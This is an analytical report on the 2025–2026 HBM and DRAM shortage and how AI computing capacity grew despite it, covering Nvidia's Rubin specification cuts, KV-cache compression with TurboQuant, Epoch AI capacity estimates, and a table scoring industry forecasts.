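In October 2026 Nvidia lowered the published HBM4 bandwidth of the Rubin GPU from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second. Amir (2026) wrote in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had edited the specifications quietly. The GPU still had 288 GB of memory. At the lower bandwidth, it can read all of a 70 GB model from memory at most 274 times a second, down from 314.

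Nvidia did not attribute the change in Vera Rubin's specifications to the memory shortage, though many accounts did. A representative told the website Wccftech that the older figures were preliminary targets and the new ones were what the system could sustain in volume production. Independent benchmarks had already used the production specifications, so their results would not change. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) gives the statement in Portuguese.

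The shortage explanation depends on how fast each pin must run. Eight HBM4 stacks with 2,048 data pins each have 16,384 pins. Each pin must carry about 10.7 gigabits a second for the stacks to reach 22 terabytes a second together, but only 9.4 for them to reach 19.2. Finished stacks vary in quality, so more of them pass when the required speed is lower. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) argues that Nvidia lowered the requirement for this reason, though this is Nexithon's inference.

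There is some evidence that HBM4 supply problems led Nvidia to lower Rubin's bandwidth target. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* relays an earlier report that suppliers were struggling to meet the target of 22 terabytes per second and that early shipments would reach about 20. But Samsung and SK hynix had announced HBM4 at 11.7 gigabits per second per pin, and Micron at more than 11, all fast enough for the old target. Those announcements do not show how many stacks reached such speeds in volume production.

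Nvidia also cut the speed of NVLink, its connection between GPUs, by 17%. NVLink does not use HBM, so a memory shortage is unlikely to explain this cut. A limit in the GPU or the whole system, such as power or signal quality, could explain both cuts. The evidence is consistent with Nvidia lowering its memory requirements so that more memory would qualify, but does not establish that this was its reason.

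Nvidia cut the specifications of its eight-GPU system by more. PCWPlus.hu's *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that the system's memory fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes and its bandwidth from 176 to 130 terabytes a second. Those figures are roughly consistent with GPUs that have seven working memory stacks instead of eight. Nvidia already sells most H100s with one of their six stacks switched off, and it may be doing the same here to use more of the packages it makes.

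Even after the cut, Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra. The first target, in March 2025, was only 13 terabytes a second, according to Windows Report.

### Sharing memory and moving data to cheaper tiers

Accelerators can also save memory by sharing one copy of a model. DeepSeek R1's 670 GB of weights fit on three 288 GB accelerators. If the 72 accelerators in a Vera Rubin rack work in groups of three, the rack stores 24 copies, which take up 16 of its 20.7 terabytes of HBM and leave 4.7 for KV caches. If all 72 share one copy, about 20 terabytes are left. At 1 GB per user, the rack then has room for 20,000 users instead of 4,700.

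The accelerators then have to exchange data for every token they produce, so they need very fast links, which is one reason the cut to NVLink matters. In practice the saving is smaller, because operators often keep extra copies of the most heavily used parts of a model.

AI agents can share KV caches in a similar way. *PolyKV* (2026) proposes a compressed pool of cached text that several agents can read. If ten agents used the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 to work on the same 128,000-token document, separate caches would take up 429 GB, compared with 43 GB for one shared copy. Each agent would still need its own memory for whatever it adds.

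Firms can also move data out of HBM when the accelerator is not using it. In March 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced storage racks as part of the Vera Rubin platform. When a user pauses, the system can copy the conversation's KV cache to ordinary DRAM or flash and bring it back when the user returns. Otherwise it must keep the cache in HBM or reprocess the whole conversation.

How long a returning user waits depends on the type of memory that holds the cache. At the typical speeds Ma and Patterson give, one DDR5 module could return a 43 GB cache in 0.8 seconds, while one flash card would need 11 seconds. With 32 flash cards in parallel, it would take about a third of a second. That is fast enough for a returning user but much too slow for writing an answer, because the accelerator has to read the cache again for every token. Cheap storage therefore leaves more HBM for active conversations but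 cannot replace HBM.

Rani Borkar, who heads hardware for Microsoft's Azure cloud, said in September that memory was "a system problem" and that people were wrong to see it as a supply problem. Peddie explains that she wanted to measure how much useful work a data centre does after allowing for idle memory and accelerators waiting for data. If better scheduling got 5% more work out of $190 billion of equipment, the gain would equal $9.5 billion of new purchases. This approach is particularly attractive when new memory is hard to buy at any price.

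### TurboQuant and smaller KV caches

The best-known attempt to reduce memory use was TurboQuant, a method developed by researchers at Google and elsewhere that stores each number in the KV cache with fewer bits. A cache usually uses 16 bits per number, which allows 65,536 different values. With three bits, only eight are possible, so the method has to choose them well.

The cache consists of vectors, which are lists of numbers, often 128 at a time. The simpler version of the method works like this:

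1. It multiplies each vector by a fixed random rotation. This keeps the vector's length but spreads large values over the whole list. For example, one rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which is easier to round accurately because no number is much larger than the others.
2. After the rotation, the numbers follow nearly the same bell curve whatever the text was about. The best rounding values can therefore be calculated in advance. For three bits they are about ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344 and ±2.152, measured in standard deviations.
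3. It rounds each number to the nearest of these values and stores a three-bit code. A value of 0.6, for instance, becomes 0.756.
4. When the model needs the vector, the system looks up the codes and reverses the rotation.

*PolyKV* also gives an error bound for TurboQuant. With b bits per number, the average squared error is at most about 2.7 ÷ 4ᵇ of the vector's squared length, so each extra bit cuts the bound to a quarter. No method can do better than 1 ÷ 4ᵇ, so TurboQuant is within a factor of about 2.7 of the theoretical limit. At three bits, the actual error is about 3%.

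Many older methods have to analyze a sample of the data before they can compress it. *TurboQuant* (2025) explains that this works poorly for a KV cache, which gains new vectors with every token. TurboQuant can compress each vector immediately.

The paper tested the method on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, the model averaged 50.06 points with either a full 16-bit cache or 3.5 bits per number, and 49.44 with 2.5 bits. In another test, the model had to find a sentence hidden in texts of up to 104,000 tokens, and it did equally well with a cache a quarter of the normal size. These are good results, but the model is small, and neither test measures how rounding errors affect an agent that works for hours.

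The larger Llama 3's cache for a 128,000-token text takes up 42.9 GB at 16 bits. At 3.5 bits it would take up 9.4 GB (42.9 × 3.5 ÷ 16), plus a few per cent for storing the lengths of the vectors. The table leaves out this addition and uses the earlier example of a 288 GB Blackwell Ultra with 70 GB of weights.

| Bits per number | Cache for one long text | Long conversations at once | Tokens a second in total |
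|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42.9 GB | 5 | 140 |
| 3.5 | 9.4 GB | 23 | 640 |
| 2.5 | 6.7 GB | 32 | 900 |

Output rises about as much as the number of conversations, because the accelerator can still read its whole memory 28 times a second. The calculation does not include the work of decoding the compressed numbers.

Compressing the cache does not shrink the model's weights, so it helps much less with a model like DeepSeek R1, whose cache is already compact. At 16 bits per number, R1's cache takes up about 2.2 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens (the 1 GB per user used above is consistent with eight-bit storage). Serving 50 such users therefore takes about 780 GB, of which 670 GB is weights. Compressing the cache to 3.5 bits per number would lower the total to about 695 GB, a saving of 11%. If an operator already stores its cache in eight bits, the cache would shrink by a factor of 2.3 instead of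 4.6. Compressing the cache also does not reduce the arithmetic needed to process a prompt or the memory needed to train a model.

### Memory shares and prices after March

Google publicised TurboQuant on 24 March 2026, eleven months after the paper came out, and advertised a sixfold memory saving. Shares in Micron, SanDisk, Western Digital and Seagate fell. Investors seem to have sold anything connected with storage, since Western Digital and Seagate make hard disks, which are far too slow to hold an active KV cache. It is hard to say how much of the fall TurboQuant caused, because investors had other worries that month, including the cancelled expansion of OpenAI's site in Abilene.

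Retail prices of memory modules eased over the following months but stayed far above normal. Contract prices, which matter much more to memory makers, kept rising, and TrendForce forecast an increase of about 60% in the second quarter. By 8 May, SK hynix's shares had reached a record, up 154% since the start of the year, according to The Korea Times.

Demand was unlikely to drop quickly in any case, because AI companies first had to add the method to their own systems, and many could use the freed memory to serve customers they had been turning away.

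### Usage limits and closed products

In late March some of Anthropic's heaviest users used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic said sessions would count more heavily against the limits at peak times. It also stopped some outside tools, such as the agent OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* presents these restrictions as signs of a general shortage of computing power.

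Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI computing, told the magazine that flat-rate subscriptions suit AI badly. A customer who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much. The provider can raise the price, limit use or send easy questions to a smaller model. Heim thought AI companies preferred to limit use because that let everyone keep using the product.

Anthropic's problem was partly one of planning. Data centres are expensive, so a company does not want to build more than it needs, but it cannot predict demand accurately. Heim thought OpenAI could offer more use for the same money because it had more computing capacity. That fits the explanation from Anthropic's staff that the company had underestimated its growth. Neither Heim nor the staff singled out memory.

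OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while its coding assistant Codex was growing to four million developers a week. Scientific American links the two to pressure on computing in general. Making video takes a lot of computing, so closing Sora could free accelerators for Codex, but the closure does not show that HBM in particular was short.

The hyperscalers were similarly broad when they said they could not meet demand for AI computing. They were referring to capacity as a whole, which depends on processors, buildings and electricity as well as memory. When Microsoft discussed components with investors in April, it described their effect on its costs.

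Heim named memory as one reason the industry could not expand faster, saying, "Right now we don't have enough memory." He also pointed to gas turbines and to TSMC's reluctance to build factories before it was sure of customers. The memory shortage may therefore have contributed to the usage limits by slowing the supply of accelerators, but the companies did not give it as the reason.

Usage limits also depend on how much computing a company reserves for its own research and development. Heim cited reports that this work took around 60% of AI companies' computing. At that split, a company that moved a tenth of its total capacity from research to customers would raise the customers' share from 40% to 50% and could handle 25% more usage without buying more chips.

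## Autumn 2026: how far AI computing capacity grew despite the shortage

AI companies kept adding computing power quickly while memory was scarce. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

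That slowdown came too early for the shortage of autumn 2025 to have caused it. Epoch AI's earlier quarterly estimates are in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its computing power relative to one H100. For Nvidia and Google together, they add up to 91,000 in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, a 5.9-fold increase. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, they grew 2.6-fold, from 394,000 to just over a million. Growth had settled near its present rate a year before ordinary memory ran short. HBM and packaging were already scarce by then and may have contributed to the slowdown, but sales that start from almost nothing rarely keep growing sixfold a year anyway.

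### Growth in sales and growth in the total

Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It described this as growth in the total computing capacity available, but Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, describes fitting the 3.3-fold trend to quarterly sales as well. Most of the difference between the earlier and newer figures probably comes from the dates, because the newer one leaves out 2023. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies sales by 37.5, an average of about 3.3-fold a year.

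For a while after sales growth slows, the total number of chips sold grows faster than annual sales. Suppose companies sell 1 million chips in one year, 6 million in the next, then 15 million, then 37.5 million. Annual sales grow 2.5-fold in each of the last two years, while the total sold so far grows 3.1-fold (from 7 million to 22 million) and then 2.7-fold (to 59.5 million). If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total gradually falls toward 2.5-fold too.

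Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and that total capacity grew about threefold (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). It estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

Epoch AI also found some evidence that sales growth had slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. Ordinary errors in the estimates could have made steady growth look like a slowdown.

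The rounded totals show how small those errors could be. Companies had sold nearly 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, about 12 million by the middle of 2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. A 2.6-fold rise in the year to mid-2026 brings the total to about 31 million. On these numbers, companies sold 5.3 million in the first half of 2025 and 11 million in the first half of 2026, only 2.1 times as many. But if the true total for mid-2026 were 7% higher, first-half sales would again have grown 2.5-fold.

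Errors of 7% are quite possible. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators sold by October 2025, while Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had announced 3 million.

A pause between chip generations could also explain a temporary dip. When a faster generation ships, the computing power sold jumps even if the number of chips does not. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

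### The latest shipments from Google and Nvidia

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average TPU was about 21% more powerful, but most of the growth came from shipping more chips. Each TPU needs its own HBM, so Broadcom must have obtained much more HBM that quarter or used up stocks.

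Broadcom's revenue from all AI chips rose 221% from a year earlier to $16.7 billion, and the company expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

Nvidia's revenue also doubled. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Data-centre revenue was 110% higher than a year before. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that held in 2026, the 2.1-fold rise in data-centre revenue meant that Nvidia sold about 2.7 times as much computing power. The increase may be smaller, because component costs were rising.

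*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. That is nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Blackwell had brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius were receiving Rubin racks. So although HBM4 supply may have contributed to the bandwidth cut in October, it had not prevented a large launch.

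Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, excluding sales of data-centre chips to China. That quarter has an extra week, so weekly revenue would rise only about 4%, after a 20% increase the quarter before. The slower growth could reflect limited supply or a cautious forecast.

Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75% to 71–72%. Shilov reports that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year. Expensive memory and the launch of a complicated new product are both likely causes of the higher costs.

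Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter. Its production costs are about $29 billion a quarter, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at that rate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75%. If production costs also grew 75% a year, the commitments would cover a little under two years. They include more than memory, but Nvidia would have little reason to order so many other parts if it expected to get few extra memory chips.

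### The largest data centre

In August 2024 the largest AI data centre, Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had the computing power of about 80,000 H100 chips. By late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus had the computing power of about 760,000. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre doubled every seven months over this period. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July, and by November Epoch AI described it as the world's largest.

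The record for electric power has doubled more slowly, about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The two rates imply that the largest sites got roughly 40% more computing from each watt every year. Partly for this reason, a limit in gigawatts is a poor guide to computing power unless it also specifies the chips.

A single site is a poor measure of the whole industry, because a company can build a record data centre by concentrating chips it would otherwise have spread across several sites. Even a site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents would have under 4% of the world total. In June, Epoch AI did not expect the next record until October 2027, at about 2 million, while the seven-month trend would have produced more than 4 million by then. Epoch AI may not know of every planned site, but construction plans for the sites it follows were falling behind the trend before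 companies had to obtain the memory for them.

### Capacity to run AI agents

Arithmetic speed alone is a poor measure of capacity for running agents, so Epoch AI built an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index to estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An average unit of computing power could therefore handle nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

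Newer systems such as a GB200 rack can waste much less memory on copies of the model than older ones such as an H100 server. Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model that Epoch AI used in its May estimate, has 500 GB of weights. Epoch AI's figures imply a KV cache of about 4.5 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens.

| | Server with 8 H100s | Rack with 72 GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| HBM in total | 640 GB | 13,400 GB |
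| HBM left after one copy of the weights | 140 GB | 12,900 GB |
| Long conversations it can hold | 31 | about 2,900 |
| Long conversations per 100 GB of HBM | 5 | 21 |

Each gigabyte in the Blackwell rack holds more than four times as many conversations as a gigabyte in an H100 server. This compares space, not speed. Operators can also spread one copy of a model over several H100 servers if they accept slower links. Nvidia did not design these racks in response to the shortage, since it was already discussing Blackwell's price in March 2024.

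Growth of 4.6-fold is also faster than Epoch AI had forecast. In May it found that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold, and it expected capacity for running models to follow the slower of the two. If demand for tokens grows tenfold a year and capacity 4.6-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.9-fold. For the longest requests, engineers' demand, on Epoch AI's low estimate, would then overtake supply after 14 months instead of ten. It may do so sooner, because Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

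### Where the memory came from

HBM could grow quickly because it was a small part of all DRAM. The $35 billion HBM market of 2025 amounted to 2.7 billion GB at about $13 a gigabyte. Counterpoint's revenue and price estimates imply that the world produced about 13 billion GB of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. If output had grown 24% in a year, it was running at around 42 billion GB a year in the third quarter of 2025, and HBM was about 6% of that.

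Doubling the HBM supply would take another 2.7 billion GB. At the three-to-one wafer ratio, that would use the capacity needed to make about 8 billion GB of ordinary DRAM, or roughly a fifth of world output. Memory makers could provide this capacity partly by moving to newer processes and partly by delivering less to phone and PC makers, whose sales were falling. By this rough calculation, AI companies could get twice as much HBM without anyone doubling the number of memory factories.

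AI companies got more computing power mostly by buying more HBM rather than by using it more efficiently. In 2025 the four largest American chip designers spent 2.6 times as much on HBM as in 2024, and new computing capacity grew 2.7-fold, so the amount of computing per dollar of HBM hardly changed. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled. If computing sales kept growing 2.5-fold, each dollar of HBM went into about a quarter more computing power, partly because HBM prices were lower early in the year. However, each gigabyte of HBM did become much more useful for running agents.

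Nvidia could also afford to pay more for memory. Epoch AI estimates that it sold the B300 in server racks for $38,000 to $49,000 per accelerator. At about $43,000, near the middle of that range, a gross margin of 75% leaves Nvidia about $32,000 per accelerator after production costs. The chip's 288 GB of HBM costs about $4,300 at $15 a gigabyte. If the price of HBM doubled and Nvidia absorbed the whole increase, it would still keep nearly $28,000. Phone makers have no comparable margin to absorb higher memory prices.

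In June 2026, however, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of the hyperscalers Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings or raise money from investors to keep outbidding other buyers.

### How leading laboratories outgrew the total

The best-known AI laboratories have added capacity faster than the industry overall. OpenAI had data centres with 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly fourfold growth a year.

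OpenAI's computing capacity could grow faster than the total because OpenAI had only about 10% to 15% of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%, and the five laboratories with the most capacity probably had less than half. The rest served smaller AI developers, cloud customers and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements for Instagram.

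A laboratory with enough money can take over capacity from these other users. Anthropic, for instance, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic a lot of computing power without requiring any new memory chips. Deals like this also push up prices for everyone else. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

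Epoch AI points out that individual laboratories cannot keep growing faster than the world total indefinitely. If two laboratories had 20% of the world's capacity and quadrupled their own every year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% in about five. If the total grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, they would reach 40% in about 1.6 years and 80% in 3.2. Once they used most of the total, they could grow only about as fast as chipmakers expanded it. For them to keep quadrupling their capacity after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level that could already be $1 trillion in 2027.

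Later data suggest that the leading AI companies were still gaining computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A memory shortage could therefore slow the growth of the world's AI computing capacity for several years before it slowed growth at the leading laboratories. Smaller developers and other cloud customers would be affected first, so rapid growth at OpenAI and Anthropic is not evidence that memory was plentiful.

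### What plentiful memory would have changed

Nobody can observe how fast AI capacity would have grown in 2026 with plentiful memory. Epoch AI counts only the chips that companies sold, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many accelerators the industry lost or delayed because of the memory shortage.

In the last quarter of 2025, the four designers used 84% of TSMC's packaging capacity. If the other 16% was idle only because HBM was short, more HBM would have let them package up to about 19% more accelerators. The real loss was probably smaller, because some of that 16% was in use or unsuitable for Blackwell.

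At 2.5-fold growth a year, even a substantial loss of production amounts to a fairly short delay. If a shortage reduces sales by a fraction f, the time it takes sales to reach the level they would otherwise have had is:

delay in months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ln 2.5

| Accelerator sales lost to the memory shortage | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months |
| 33% | 5.3 months |
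| 50% | 9.1 months |

In late 2025, 16% of packaging capacity may have been idle, which corresponds to a delay of just over two months. A shortage that also lowered the growth rate would do more harm, because the gap would widen each year.

It is harder to put an upper limit on how much computing capacity the memory shortage may have prevented in 2026. Packaging and 3-nanometre wafers were also scarce, so even with more HBM, those shortages would soon have limited production.

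Evidence is mixed on whether construction and installation limited computing capacity. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, needed about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025 it needed only weeks, which suggests that it was short of chips rather than places to put them. But Alderson's report of GB200 racks delayed by liquid cooling suggests that installation did hold back some capacity. Epoch AI's sales figures include chips still waiting for power or cooling. It estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation.

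Some delays had nothing to do with memory. In July 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed a SemiAnalysis report that problems with a large circuit board had set back Nvidia's new rack for Rubin Ultra, and that customers had rejected a temporary replacement.

### Testing the limits in gigawatts

The most specific forecasts are Alderson's limit of 15 gigawatts and the IEA's limit of 25 gigawatts a year, and both can be roughly checked against sales figures. A GB200 accelerator has about 2.5 times the 8-bit computing power of an H100 and needs about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment. The 11 million H100-equivalents that companies sold in the first half of 2026 would therefore equal about 4.5 million GB200s and need about 8.5 gigawatts, more than the 7.5 gigawatts Alderson had allowed for the whole year.

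Nvidia's results provide a separate check on how much capacity grew. Chips and servers usually make up 80% to 85% of its data-centre revenue, so they would have brought in about $89 billion in the quarter to October. At $43,000 each, that is about 2 million accelerators, which would need almost 4 gigawatts of power. Rubin costs more than Blackwell, so Nvidia sold fewer chips than this estimate, but each Rubin also draws more power.

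At that rate, Nvidia alone would sell nearly 16 gigawatts of chips in a year. In January 2026 Nvidia's chips made up a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. If Nvidia still had about that share, the industry was selling around 25 gigawatts of chips a year by autumn.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a fifth, but Alderson's limit was too low by much more than that. Companies had probably sold 15 gigawatts of new accelerators by around the end of 2026, a year before his deadline, although some had not yet been installed.

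Sales have stayed within the IEA's limit so far. Sales for all of 2026 were probably a little over 20 gigawatts. If the computing capacity sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and each watt yields 40% more computing, sales in 2027 would be well over 30 gigawatts. Sales near 25 gigawatts would support the IEA's forecast, though a shortage of packaging or electricity could also keep them that low.

### Scoring the forecasts

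The table shows how the main forecasts about memory and AI capacity had fared by early December 2026. It omits claims that nobody can test, such as Hassabis's suggestion that component shortages slowed research. A verdict of "borne out" means that the predicted result happened, whether or not the forecaster's reasoning was right.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
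| September 2023 | Liu of TSMC: limits on AI chip supply ease in about 18 months | March 2025 | Wrong | AI chips used 99% of packaging capacity in early 2025 |
| June 2024 | Micron: HBM helps to keep all DRAM tight | No date | Borne out | Ordinary DRAM ran short from autumn 2025 |
| August 2024 | Epoch AI: a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is possible, and power is the first limit | 2030 | Not yet due | |
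| 2024 | Azhar and colleagues: running generative AI takes about 34% of capacity | 2028 | Not yet due | Their assumption that component limits end in 2025 was wrong |
| September 2024 | Morgan Stanley: ordinary DRAM declines through 2026 | End of 2026 | Wrong | Contract prices rose about sixfold from summer 2025 |
| September 2024 | Bain: HBM demand is 60% to 65% above its 2023 level | 2026 | Wrong | Four designers' HBM spending rose 2.6-fold in 2025 alone |
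| September 2024 | Shinyoung: HBM demand exceeds supply by about 16% | 2025 | Direction borne out | Makers could not meet all orders; the size is unknown |
| July 2025 | Goldman Sachs: HBM prices fall | 2026 | Borne out early in the year | Contract prices fell in the first quarter but were rising by autumn |
| July 2025 | Goldman Sachs: HBM supply outgrows demand | 2026 | Wrong | HBM stayed short |
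| July 2025 | TrendForce: DRAM prices may fall | Late 2025 | Wrong | Contract prices rose 45% to 50% in the last quarter |
| November 2025 | Counterpoint: DRAM prices rise 30%, then another 20% | Early 2026 | Wrong (too low) | They nearly tripled over the two quarters |
| January 2026 | Oxford Economics: electronics makers suffer most and AI demand partly shields IT services | 2026 | Borne out | Phone and PC shipments fell while data-centre sales doubled |
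| January 2026 | Alderson: DRAM supports 15 gigawatts of AI infrastructure | End of 2027 | Wrong | Sales probably passed 15 gigawatts about a year early |
| February 2026 | Patel and colleagues: memory prices are not close to their peak | No date | Borne out | DRAM contract prices doubled again after the first quarter |
| April 2026 | Pichai: memory makers cannot raise capacity dramatically | Short term | Borne out | DRAM shipments grew about 4% in the third quarter |
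| April 2026 | IEA: HBM allows at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year | End of 2027 | Not yet due | Sales were near that rate by autumn |
| April 2026 | IEA: HBM stays short | At least the end of 2027 | Not yet due | Still short in late 2026 |
| April 2026 | Nikkei Asia: supply covers about 60% of HBM demand | End of 2027 | Not yet due | |
| April 2026 | Alderson: computing shortages define the next 18 to 24 months | Late 2027 or early 2028 | Not yet due | |
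| May 2026 | Micron: the memory shortage outlasts the year | End of 2026 | Borne out, barring a collapse in December | Contract prices were still rising in the last quarter |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI: world computing capacity grows about threefold in the year | End of 2026 | Not yet due | It grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI: capacity for running models grows 3.4-fold a year | No end date | Not yet due | Capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 |
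| June 2026 | Baker: DRAM takes 30% to 40% of hyperscalers' capital spending | 2027 | Not yet due | |

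## Late 2026: forecasts of shortage and of glut to 2030

In late 2026 forecasters broadly agreed that DRAM would stay scarce for most of 2027. They disagreed about 2028 and later, when the new factories should be producing in volume.

SK hynix said on 28 October that the shortage could last through 2030, one of the latest end dates forecast. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of its parent group, had said over the summer that 2027 would bring the worst shortage in the industry's history. He expected demand for AI chips to grow by 60% to 100% that year and overall memory demand to grow by 50% to 60%, according to 鲍 in *存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄*.

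Gerry Chen, chief executive of the module maker Team Group, said on 2 November that the worst of the shortage would last until mid-2027. He saw "no downward price trend whatsoever" in 2027 and did not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). The consulting firm Deloitte did not expect new supply until 2029 or 2030 and thought prices could stay high until then if hyperscalers kept buying.

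SK hynix and Team Group both sell memory, so they gain if customers believe their forecasts of shortage. A cloud company that expects a shortage until 2030 is more likely to sign a five-year agreement with a minimum price. Team Group buys chips and resells them on modules, so rising prices make its existing stock more valuable. Its gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter. But Chen also had direct evidence of scarcity. He said suppliers were not delivering enough under their contracts, so Team Group had to buy on the spot market at 30% to 50% above contract prices.

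Deloitte does not sell memory, but it took its 2029 date from a magazine article, and several factories should open well before then. The date may refer to factories that makers approved in 2026, since Deloitte says a memory factory often takes three to five years to build and bring to full production.

### How the end date moved

In October 2025 TrendForce expected DDR5 contract prices to rise throughout 2026, mainly in the first half, according to I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. At the start of 2026 many in the industry hoped for relief that year, because new capacity was opening and consumer demand had weakened. By June it had not come, according to IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), which predicted that shortages of some products would last beyond 2027.

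In February a Micron executive said the company's Idaho factory would produce no "meaningful output" until 2028, because customers first had to test and accept the chips. Tom's Guide's *Someone asked me today how long the DRAM supply shortage would last* also quotes the analyst Jukan Choi, who had been predicting that the shortage would end in 2028 but began to doubt this when he saw industry data suggesting that DRAM capacity would grow by only 4.8% a year through 2030. In March Hwang (2026) noted in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* that some analysts expected a shortage until 2030, but Hwang thought 2028 was the more likely turning point.

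The longest forecasts extended about one year ahead in October 2025 and four years ahead a year later. Part of the change was justified because demand kept exceeding expectations, but sellers' forecasts moved much more than those of independent researchers. Hwang's date of 2028 was still close to TrendForce's in November.

### TrendForce's revision in November

On 30 July TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) still predicted rising DRAM prices in 2027. By 18 November TrendForce expected the increases to shrink from 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 to 0–5% in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Counterpoint expected prices to stabilize around the middle of the year.

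TrendForce lowered its forecast again a week later, and on 27 November it published two scenarios for conventional DRAM. In the main one, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall for every type of DRAM from the first quarter of 2028. In the pessimistic one, they start falling in the last quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) gives TrendForce's reasons:

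- The results of the US midterm elections might slow data-centre construction.
- Nvidia might change how it helps to finance "neoclouds", the smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI computing.
- New American export rules limit the supply of advanced chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies.
- PC and phone makers could not absorb much more of the cost of memory.

In an early sign of weaker demand, some Chinese cloud companies began in the fourth quarter to cut the server DRAM they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term agreements. North American companies quickly bought that supply, so memory makers lost no sales but became more dependent on a few American customers.

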